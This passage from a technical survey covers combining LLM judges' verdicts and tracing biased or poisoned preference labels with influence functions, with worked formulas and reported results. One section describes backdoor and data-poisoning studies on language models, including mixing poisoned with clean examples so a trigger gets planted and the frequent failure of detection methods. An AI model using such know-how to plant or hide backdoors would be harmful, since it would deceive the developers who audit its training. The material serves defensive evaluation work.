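If $\pi_a$ is the overall share of label $a$, $x_{ik}$ is judge $k$'s verdict on answer $i$, and $\theta^{(k)}_{ab}$ is the probability that judge $k$ says $b$ when the truth is $a$, the updated probability $q_i(a)$ that answer $i$ has label $a$ is

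$$q_i(a) \propto \pi_a \prod_k \theta^{(k)}_{a,\,x_{ik}}.$$

Suppose safe and unsafe answers are equally common, and the tables show that three judges are right 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. If the first two say "safe" and the third says "unsafe", the odds that the answer is safe are 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 to 1. The "unsafe" vote counts as evidence of safety because the third judge is usually wrong.

Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the procedure can still settle on a poor solution, so the starting guess matters. The model also assumes that every answer has one true label, so sincere disagreement among people looks like error.

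### A shortcut for three judges

For yes-or-no verdicts, simple arithmetic can replace the alternating procedure. Write a "safe" vote as +1 and an "unsafe" vote as −1, and suppose that judge $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, whichever label is correct. Let

$$m_k = 2p_k - 1,$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a judge that is always wrong.

The product of two judges' votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the expected product is

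$$c_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) - p_1(1-p_2) - (1-p_1)p_2 = m_1m_2.$$

A developer can measure $c_{12}$ without knowing any true labels. With a third judge, there are three such products and three unknowns, and

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{m_1m_2\cdot m_1m_3}{m_2m_3} = m_1^2.$$

Take judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so that $m$ is 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6. The developer sees only how often they agree:

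| Pair of judges | Share of answers on which they agree | Expected product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 26% | −0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 32% | −0.36 |

The formula gives $m_1^2 = 0.48 \times (-0.48)/(-0.36) = 0.64$, so $m_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 or −0.6 for each of the other two. The product $m_1 m_2$ is positive and the other two products are negative, so $m_1$ and $m_2$ have the same sign and $m_3$ has the opposite sign. If most of the judges are better than chance, the accuracies must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and judge 3 is the inverted one.

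The estimate becomes unreliable when one judge's accuracy is close to chance. If judge 2 had an accuracy of 0.52, $c_{23}$ would be −0.024. On 400 answers its standard error would be about 0.05, so the formula for judge 1 would divide by a number that can't be distinguished from zero.

### Flipping every judge gives the same data

This method has to assume that most judges are better than chance, because changing the sign of every $m$ leaves every product unchanged. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 therefore fit the votes exactly as well as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The full Dawid-Skene model has the same problem, since swapping the names of the two true labels and adjusting the tables to match fits the votes equally well. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which the majority is right. If two of three judges have independently learned a reversed idea of safety,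 the accurate judge will appear to be the reversed one in that solution.

A few trusted labels can usually show which solution is correct. Judge 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. A developer who compares its answers with three trusted labels, and picks the 90% solution if at least two match and the 10% solution otherwise, will be correct 97% of the time.

### Two judges with the same bad rubric

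Now suppose that two judges share a bad rubric and always give the same verdict, and that each is right 40% of the time. Beside them is an honest judge with an accuracy of 0.9, whose errors are independent of theirs. The true values of $m$ are −0.2 for each member of the pair and 0.8 for the honest judge. The product for the pair is 1, because they always agree, and the product of the honest judge with either of them is 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The shortcut then gives

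$$m_{\text{pair}}^2 = \frac{1\times(-0.16)}{-0.16} = 1, \qquad m_{\text{honest}}^2 = \frac{(-0.16)\times(-0.16)}{1} = 0.0256.$$

Under the usual assumption that most judges are better than chance, the method gives the pair a perfect accuracy and the honest judge 0.42. More answers would not help, because this solution already matches the frequency of every voting pattern exactly. Using trusted labels only to choose between the two solutions would not help either, because the flipped solution gives the pair an accuracy of zero and the honest judge 0.58. The developer would have to use them to measure each judge's accuracy directly.

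A fourth judge can reveal that something is wrong. If all four judges err independently, then

$$c_{12}c_{34} = c_{13}c_{24} = c_{14}c_{23},$$

since each side equals $m_1m_2m_3m_4$. Add a second honest judge with an accuracy of 0.8. Multiplying the product for the honest judges by the product for the bad pair gives 0.48 × 1 = 0.48, while each of the other two pairings gives (−0.16) × (−0.12) ≈ 0.02. The mismatch shows that two judges share errors, but not which two. The votes fit a bad pair copying each other beside two honest judges, and they fit equally well a perfect pair beside two judges with a common fault.

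The developer may know from outside the data which judges are likely to duplicate each other's errors, such as those with the same rubric or the same base model. Treating each such group as one voter removes the duplication. With one member of the bad pair removed, the shortcut recovers accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4.

### How far real judges are from independent

Acharya and colleagues measured how often pairs of judges both landed close to the reference score on the same answer. Across 13 language models and two datasets, the average correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53. If $N$ judges have errors with correlation $\gamma$, they are worth about

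$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At $\gamma = 0.5$, three judges are worth 1.5, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Part of the correlation comes from some answers being harder to score than others, but that breaks the independence assumption too.

Dawid-Skene can become overconfident because it counts each agreeing judge as new evidence, so 38 judges that share a bias can push a wrong label close to certainty. In Li's results for JudgeBench before recalibration, it chose the right answer 70.9% of the time, about the same as a majority vote. Its log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.68, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering "50%".

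Sometimes the labels themselves get worse. *CARE* compared several ways of combining the verdicts of 11 to 20 small language models, including two versions of its own method. The table gives their accuracy.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
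| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three datasets and lost slightly on SHP. On the two PKU datasets it scored about 15 points below the majority vote, not much better than guessing. *CARE* does not examine why, but a group of judges with a shared bias could have this effect, as the bad pair did in the example.

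### Modelling the shared causes of error

The method in *CARE* allows judges to err together. It treats each judge's score as the result of true quality, a few hidden influences and direct links between particular judges. The version for numerical scores starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, in which an entry is zero when two judges have nothing more in common once all the other scores are known. It splits this matrix into two parts:

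$$\Theta = S - L.$$

$S$ is mostly zeros and contains the direct links between judges, such as links between near-copies. $L$ has low rank, which means a few hidden influences account for all of it. CARE-SVD treats the strongest one as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.

CARE-Tensor is designed for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It uses $S$ to divide the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once quality and the hidden influence are known. It then generalizes the three-judge shortcut, replacing single judges with groups and products of two scores with products of three.

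CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and Dawid-Skene on all six datasets in the table, while CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three of them. On six other datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error of the five methods tested. Its largest improvement over the majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback. Its error there was 9% lower than that of a plain average, which is a more natural baseline for numerical scores.

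These tests used ordinary judges without deliberately harmful rubrics. The closest thing to a shared fault was the judges' tendency to mark worthless answers correct, such as the bare words "Thought process:". A majority of the judges accepted six kinds of such answers between 44% and 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted two of the six kinds, but accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time.

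The hidden influences can also help diagnose judges' biases. On a set of peer reviews, one of them correlated with review length (0.49), which suggests a bias toward long reviews. On PKU's safety data, the strongest correlation was again with length, but it was only 0.12, so the influence remained largely unexplained.

The assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence fails when a bad rubric is common enough. If six of ten judges score only length and the other four score only quality, length is the strongest influence, and CARE-SVD would identify length as quality. *CARE* suggests checking against a small set of human ratings when this might happen, which again requires trusted labels.

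### Rankings that judges alone cannot settle

Developers often want to rank several AI models rather than label individual answers. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, studied when the judges' scores alone are enough for that. With two score levels, a single imperfect judge suffices under two conditions. It must be better than chance, and it must have the same error rates for every model. If it passes a good answer with probability $t$ and a bad one with probability $f$, then a model whose answers are good with probability $\theta$ passes at the rate

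$$f + (t-f)\,\theta.$$

This rises with $\theta$ whenever $t > f$, so the pass rates put the models in the right order even if $t$ and $f$ are unknown. A judge that favours one company's models breaks the second condition. If judges break it only by favouring their own answers, the ranking can still be recovered from at least two judges and four models.

With three or more levels, the guarantee disappears. Suppose that a judge scores two models from 1 to 3 as follows:

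| Model | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 50% | 15% |

If the judge is always right, A averages 1.9 and B averages 1.8. But the judge might be harsh, with a 50% chance of taking one point off any answer that deserves a 2 or a 3. In that case, 40% of A's answers deserve a 1 and 60% a 3, for an average of 2.2, while 70% of B's deserve a 2 and 30% a 3, for an average of 2.3. Both explanations fit the same scores, but the first ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher.

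Vossler and colleagues prove the general result with geometry. They draw a judge's error table as a triangle whose corners are the score distributions for answers that deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3. Each model is a point inside the triangle. Different triangles can enclose the same points but rank them differently.

They conclude that no way of averaging or combining judges can overcome this limit. However, the proof considers only each judge's overall score distribution for each model, not which judges agreed on which answers. Agreement on individual answers carries more information than totals, so three judges with independent errors could in principle be enough to distinguish the two explanations. But LLM judges' errors don't seem to be independent. Collapsing a longer scale to pass or fail isn't a complete solution either, because the error rates then depend on how many of a model's answers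 are borderline.

Vossler and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to five benchmarks and gradually relaxed the assumption that judges treat all AI models alike. The rankings hardly changed on three benchmarks, with correlations above 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.86 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro. The Bayesian model also produced a range for each AI model's rank, meant to contain the true rank 95% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the ranges contained it 74% of the time, compared with 37% for the usual method, which accounts for random variation but not for bad judging. A ranking that changes when the assumptions are relaxed should be checked against trusted labels before anyone relies on it.

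### What a few trusted labels add

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combined a small set of human labels with a much larger set from one LLM judge. They wanted to estimate how often a model fails. If the judge flags a share $J$ of all answers, catches real failures at the rate $t$ and flags good answers at the rate $f$, the true failure rate is

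$$\theta = \frac{J-f}{t-f}.$$

With $J = 20\%$, $t = 80\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the failure rate is about 14%. If $f$ is 15% instead, the failure rate is about 8%. We cannot estimate $t$ and $f$ precisely enough from a handful of human labels to rule out either failure rate.

Shen and colleagues therefore estimate all three quantities together while keeping $t$ and $f$ within ranges that the human labels make plausible. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, the allowed range for $t$ would run from about 67% to 87%. The ranges narrow with more human labels.

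This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with the best methods that did not divide up the data, roughly the same gain as adding 10% more human labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately brought the reduction to about 30% when labels were scarce.

However, if the true error rates lie outside the limits, the estimate has a bias that more data does not remove. The researchers show that when failures are rare, an error in $f$ distorts the estimate more than an equal error in $t$, as in the example. The method also assumes that the human-labelled answers resemble the rest, so it would miss a judge that judged badly only on a topic absent from the labelled set.

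When trusted labels reveal that a judge is weak, Li argues for keeping it and calibrating its votes. In theory, an extra judge cannot make the best possible prediction worse, because the developer can ignore its votes. But this holds only when the developer knows exactly how every judge errs and how their errors are related.

The credible part of Li's evidence favours dropping weak judges. Before recalibration, keeping only the three most accurate judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.3% on JudgeBench and from 93.6% to 95.7% on RewardBench. Weak judges that share errors can outvote better ones when the formula assumes their errors are independent. Li reports that recalibration reverses the result, but the recalibrated losses are implausibly low.

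Calibration against trusted labels would have been enough in the example with the shared rubric. It gives the honest judge a weight of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and each member of the bad pair a weight of $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. The formula wrongly counts the pair as two independent judges, but their combined weight of $-0.81$ is too small in magnitude to overrule the honest judge, so the panel is right 90% of the time. A majority vote would have followed the pair and been right 40% of the time.

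For larger panels, Li's rule is a reasonable compromise. It removes a judge whose measured accuracy is more than two standard errors below 50%, or below about 40% when there are 100 trusted labels. It also removes a judge if software cannot read the verdict in around 30% or more of its replies.

### Taking the median instead of the mean

A developer who cannot identify the bad judge can still limit the damage. Acharya and colleagues use a standard model from robust statistics, in which judge $i$'s score comes from

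$$(1-\alpha_i)\,P_i + \alpha_i\,Q_i.$$

$P_i$ is a sound distribution centred on the deserved score, $\alpha_i$ is the chance that the judge fails, and $Q_i$ can be anything at all. They replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert.$$

When judges give a single score, this is the ordinary median. Suppose five judges score a dangerous answer that deserves 0.5, and judges with a harmful rubric give it 4.0.

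| Bad judges | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.16 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0, 4.0 | 1.84 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.3, 0.4, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 2.54 | 4.0 |

The mean score gets worse with each additional bad judge. The median score does not change until the bad judges are a majority, and then it is further from the truth than the mean.

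When judges score several qualities at once, no simple formula gives the geometric median, so software finds it by repeated averaging. It starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by the distance between that judge's scores and the current estimate, and averages again. In the panel with one bad judge, a single step moves the estimate from 1.16 to 0.67.

The protection rests on a geometric fact. If at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores lie within a distance $r$ of the truth, with $\alpha$ below one half, then the geometric median lies within

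$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\; r,$$

wherever the remaining scores are. With one bad judge in five, the multiplier is 1.03, and with two it is 1.34. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half.

Acharya and colleagues combine this with an estimate of how likely the sound judges are to cluster around the truth. As they acknowledge, the resulting bound is uninformative for a panel of three LLM judges with correlated errors, because the guaranteed probability falls below zero. The case for the median on small panels therefore rests on experiments.

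### How much the median helped

The experiments used panels of three language models and replaced individual scores at random, at rates of up to 50%. The most dramatic result came from replacement scores that could lie far outside the scale. On HelpSteer 2, where scores run from 0 to 4, the root mean squared error was about 4,951 for the mean and about 9.2 for the geometric median. Both are unusable, since any score within the scale would be off by at most 4. A developer could avoid the problem by rejecting scores outside the scale. One bad judge in five could then move the mean by at most 0.8 points, so the mean's bias is limited in practice, although it is unlimited in the theory.

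A more realistic test replaced each quality's score with the top or bottom of the scale, chosen at random. With 30% of scores replaced, the geometric median of three small models' scores had an error of 1.18, against about 1.45 for their mean. This is the best evidence for the method, because both figures come from the same judges at the same cost.

The gains were small when Acharya and colleagues reversed the scores or set them to zero, although reversal is the closest of their tests to a harmful rubric. They say that such replacements roughly preserve the mean, but this does not explain the result for zeros, which should lower it. The size of the panel may explain more. If each of the three judges fails independently on 30% of answers, at least two fail on 22% of them. When two judges give the same wrong score and the third is sound, the median equals the wrong score, while the mean moves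 only part of the way towards it. If failed scores always match and sound scores are exact, the median has a larger mean squared error than the mean once each judge fails on more than a sixth of answers. Random extreme scores do less damage to the median because two failed judges rarely give the same one.

A judge with a bad rubric fails persistently rather than at random. Persistent failures are easier for the median to filter out than random ones if only one judge in three has the rubric, because the other two always form a majority, but much harder if two judges share it. The experiments did not test either case.

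This protection reduces accuracy only slightly. When no scores were replaced, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better when the judges' errors were random and unbiased.

### Choosing which verdicts to review

The median doesn't show when most of the panel is wrong in the same way. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, call this "correlation collapse" and try to identify the individual verdicts most likely to be affected. They predict each judge's verdict from the other judges' verdicts and measure the difference. They also check whether swapping the order of the answers or altering the rubric changes the verdicts. An answer gets a high risk score if the panel is undecided, if a judge's confidence doesn't match the prediction, or if small changes alter the verdicts.

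The risk score can be computed without true labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority vote was wrong on 23.0% of test items, but on 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Ranking the items by Dawid-Skene's uncertainty instead gave an error rate of 9.3% in the least uncertain half. On Chatbot Arena, where the majority was wrong 34.3% of the time, the corresponding error rates were 19.5% with the risk score and 22.2% with Dawid-Skene's uncertainty.

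A developer could accept the low-risk verdicts and have people review the rest. But the model behind the score measures quality by the panel's consensus and requires every judge to follow that consensus at least slightly, so it cannot represent a judge that ranks worse answers above better ones. If several judges share a harmful rubric and apply it firmly regardless of answer order, their verdicts could still get low risk scores.

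## Tracing a fault back to particular labels

If the fault lies in the ratings, comparing judges with one another won't find it. The developer needs to know which ratings to remove. The direct way to find out is to delete one label, retrain the evaluator, see whether it improved, and repeat this for every other label. With 15,000 comparisons, that means 15,000 training runs. Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, estimate the results from a single trained model:

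1. Choose a small validation set of comparisons with trusted labels.
2. For each training label, estimate how removing it would change the model's loss on the validation set.
3. Rank the labels by this estimate and review those whose removal would help most.

### The formula

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training label $i$ and $L_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the validation set. The influence score is

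$$\mathcal{I}(i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ measures how the loss on label $i$ changes with the model's parameters. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ then converts that shift into a change in validation loss. A positive score means that the label is harmful, and removing it from a training set of $n$ labels should lower the validation loss by about $\mathcal{I}(i)/n$.

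Suppose a reward model has a single parameter $w$, the number of points by which it scores the longer of two answers higher. Of its 100 training labels, 60 favour the longer answer, so training gives $w = \log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. In every validation pair, the shorter answer is better. The validation gradient is 0.6, the Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the gradient of a label that favours the longer answer is −0.4. That label's score is

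$$-\frac{0.6\times(-0.4)}{0.24} = 1.0,$$

while a label that favours the shorter answer gets −1.5. The formula predicts that removing one label in favour of length will lower the validation loss by 0.0100. Retraining without it lowers the loss by 0.0101.

The formula is less reliable for large neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction, and that neural networks usually violate this assumption. The usual fixes change what the formula estimates. Even the quantity it is meant to estimate is unstable, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. It is safer to treat the scores as a ranking than as predictions.

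### Making the calculation affordable

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the main test on preference data in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. There were still 42 million parameters to train, so the Hessian had about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

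They used an approximation called DataInf, which never builds this matrix. If $v_i$ is the gradient for label $i$ and $\lambda$ a small positive constant, then

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^{\top}}{\lambda + v_i^{\top}v_i}\right).$$

The exact formula inverts an average, whereas the approximation averages many inverses, each easy to compute because it involves only one label. The approximation also needs only dot products between gradients, so Min and colleagues could compress the gradients in a way that roughly preserves those products. They shuffled each gradient's entries, flipped signs at random and added the entries up in 65,536 bins. This cut the storage for 100,000 labels from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. The two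 sets of scores correlated at 0.93 or higher.

Two other shortcuts are common. The conjugate gradient method finds $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ by successive approximation. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and checks only whether a training label and the validation set push the model in the same direction.

### Finding labels that favour length or flattery

Min and colleagues flipped some of the labels in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to imitate biased raters. They flipped 6.56% to favour the longer answer in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, as scored by two language models, in another. The validation sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which raters had preferred the shorter answer and 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one.

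The table gives each method's area under the detection curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
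| Distance from nearby validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o did and 25.6 points more than Gemini did. For sycophancy flips, the differences were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Both models are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

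The table omits an obvious baseline for length bias, a rule that flags every label favouring the longer answer. This rule would catch all the flipped labels but also flag many honest ones. Its AUC would be about 0.64 to 0.68, depending on how often the original raters preferred the shorter answer. That is better than every baseline in the table but well below the influence scores' 0.800, so the influence scores do pick up more than length.

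Even an AUC of 0.800 leaves a lot of work for reviewers. To catch 80% of the length flips, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 labels, and only one in seven of those would be a flip. For sycophancy, one in 16 flagged labels would be a flip.

The top of the ranking is more useful. Min and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original labels, without any flips. Four people, two of them co-authors of the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious comparisons without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the original label in 47 cases, compared with 13 in a random hundred. With the sycophancy validation set, they disagreed in 55 cases, compared with 33. But they also agreed with more than a third of the suspicious labels, so labels with high scores should be rechecked rather than deleted automatically.

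### The validation set decides which labels look guilty

About 50 validation comparisons were enough for length, and the gains for sycophancy levelled off at about 100. The content of the comparisons mattered far more than their number. When Min and colleagues used comparisons in which raters had preferred the *longer* answer, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.202, which means the flipped labels now looked better than the unflipped ones about 80% of the time.

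The one-parameter model behaves the same way. If its validation pairs favour the longer answer, a label favouring the longer answer scores −0.67 and one favouring the shorter answer scores 1.0, though no training label has changed. The method finds labels that oppose the validation set, so a skewed validation set will make honest raters appear to be at fault.

A fault that the validation set doesn't cover may not show up. If the bad labels affect only medicine doses, and the validation set has no questions about them, removing those labels will barely change the validation loss. In the earlier example, doses made up 20 of 1,400 answers, so a random validation set of 50 would miss the topic about half the time. A mismatch in style also matters. With 145 validation comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length was 0.620.

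In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) show how a crude standard can affect good labels. They studied a nine-billion-parameter reward model trained on 74,508 comparisons, using a method closely related to influence functions that doesn't require inverting a Hessian. The method samples many slightly altered versions of the trained model and measures how the loss on each label varies with the loss on a benchmark, RM-Bench. They then reweighted each label to try to make the model rely less on length and formatting.

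Accuracy on the pairs where style points to the wrong answer rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. But accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 comparisons in which raters had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. These labels looked like a preference for length, so their average weight had fallen to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Setting those weights back to 1 recovered about two thirds of the loss.

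A more detailed target that treated each of five subject areas separately avoided the collapse but did worse on a second benchmark, with a drop of 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Calculating the scores took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so few developers would run this as a routine check.

### Whether correcting the flagged labels helps

Min and colleagues also reversed the most suspicious labels and retrained the reward model. In the sycophancy experiment, reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic answer was better. A model trained on the original labels scored 62.6% on those pairs. Accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on pairs where the more sycophantic answer was better. The gain is probably overstated, because they measured it on the same 171 comparisons they had used to choose which labels to reverse.

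The length results are harder to interpret. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was better rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, but the reported figures imply that even the model trained on the original labels was right on only 49% of all validation pairs, which is about chance.

Pruning has had modest results so far. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, a reward model with one billion parameters and 100 validation pairs. They computed influence with conjugate gradients, removed the worst-ranked labels and retrained. Removing 10% of the labels gave the best result, a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They also left out the original posts to save computation, so the model could not check a summary against its source.

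Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared influence functions with gradient similarity. Removing the 30% of labels that gradient similarity ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing influence functions' top 30% left it at about 56%. Gradient similarity was therefore better at finding helpful labels, but removing the labels it ranked most harmful seemed to work no better than removing labels at random. They suggest that harmful labels sit where the loss curves steeply, so the Hessian matters more for them. Yet they also report that the two methods largely agreed on which labels were worst. If the methods did agree, removing either one's worst labels should have had similar effects, so the difference may be noise.

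A much larger test found that gradient similarity can pick out harmful data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) left out the Hessian because they needed only a ranking, and processed all 939,343 examples of an instruction dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients most closely matched those of unsafe answers before training cut the success rate of an automated attack on the model's safeguards by up to 22%. Filtering with an LLM judge reduced it less. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as arithmetic stories and failed attempts to use a tool. The dataset contained example answers rather than preference labels, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

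### Using the scores to correct a rater

Influence scores can also help a rater who has misunderstood the standard. Min and colleagues simulated two raters, Alice and Bob, using HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, combined the four ratings with good weights but labelled only 432 comparisons. Bob labelled 8,218 but used poor weights, for example by rewarding verbosity, which Alice penalized. Their preferences agreed about 73% of the time.

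The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each label against Alice's. They split the labels into a better and a worse half, then looked for the weights on correctness and verbosity that best separated the two. When Bob adopted these weights, his agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8 points over five versions of Bob, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. The experiment assumes that both raters see the same correctness and verbosity in every answer and differ only in how much they care about each, which makes Bob easier to correct than a real person.

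### Adding up the scores by annotator

Influence scores on a fixed validation set add up, so the predicted effect of removing all of a rater's labels is the sum of those labels' scores, divided by $n$. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using groups containing up to a quarter of the training data. Predicted and actual effects ranked the groups almost identically, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes could be far off. In the one-parameter model, removing 20 of the labels that favour length is predicted to lower the validation loss by 0.20 and actually lowers it by 0.22.

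In another dataset, Koh and colleagues found that a crowdworker's total influence was unrelated to how many examples that person contributed. All these tests used logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural reward model.

The table gives made-up totals for four raters. A positive score means harm, and the validation set includes some questions about medicine.

| Rater | Labels | Medicine | Other topics | Total | Average per label |
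|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 400 | −4 | −76 | −80 | −0.20 |
| Prefers flattery throughout | 400 | +6 | +114 | +120 | +0.30 |
| Reverses medicine only | 400 | +40 | −76 | −36 | −0.09 |
| Labelled very little | 5 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +0.40 |

The total correctly identifies the rater who prefers flattery, while the average singles out the person with five labels, who may only have been unlucky. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem with a different measure of reliability, since most of the annotators with extremely low scores on MultiPref had labelled very few comparisons.

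Neither the total nor the average reveals the rater who reverses labels on medicine questions, because the rater's 380 good labels outweigh the 20 harmful ones. Removing this rater altogether would therefore make the evaluator worse. The fault shows up only in the medicine column, which would be close to zero if the validation set had no medicine questions.

Splitting the scores by topic creates more chances for false alarms. With MultiPref's 227 annotators and 20 topics, there would be 4,540 totals to check, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 45 of them. There may also be no natural cut-off between good and bad raters, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency varied continuously, without separate groups.

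### Tests on deliberate poisoning

A backdoor is harder to trace than Min and colleagues' flipped labels, which imitate raters with an open bias. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 5,000 instructions, 5% of them with a backdoor, and then searched for the examples responsible for a bad answer. Of the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest, 3% to 5% were poisoned, about what random selection would give. With DataInf, the share was 3% to 7%. The researchers attribute these results to how closely the clean and poisoned examples resemble each other. Influence functions did much better at tracing a planted factual error, where 76% to 98% of the ten highest-ranked examples were correctly identified.

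Li and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity on each training example with its activity on the bad answer. When they used this method to find the backdoor, at least 99.9% of the top 100 results were correct. However, the method requires an answer in which the trigger has already worked, so a developer who has never seen the backdoor in action can't use it.

Other results fall between these extremes. *f-INE* (2025) used a ranking method that accounts for randomness in training. The top 20% of its ranking contained over 60% of the instructions planted to make a model negative about Joe Biden, compared with 44% for an earlier gradient method. Simpler checks can fail badly. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested whether a reward model's own scores could reveal poisoned image comparisons, and the scores caught at most 8.6% of these comparisons at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

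*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows, for a simple linear model, that when each comparison has only one label, no method can recover flipped labels unless the true score gap is on the scale of $\log n$ or more, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. When the gap is smaller, a flipped label looks just like ordinary disagreement. For 15,000 comparisons, $\log n$ is about 9.6 points, a gap at which an honest rater would prefer the lower-scoring response only about once in 15,000 labels.

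Scoring labels one at a time can also miss damage they do together. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor when a model trains on them alone, yet plant it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger is what matters. A developer who suspects a group of labels can test it by retraining without the whole group, which takes one extra training run rather than thousands.

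## Telling a poisoned annotator from a careless or dissenting one

Influence functions can show that an annotator's labels pull an evaluator away from trusted ones, but they can't show why. Suppose that four annotators each disagree with the majority on 30% of comparisons:

| Annotator | Source of the disagreement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Guesses on 60% of comparisons, and half the guesses are wrong | Discard the labels, and look at pay and workload |
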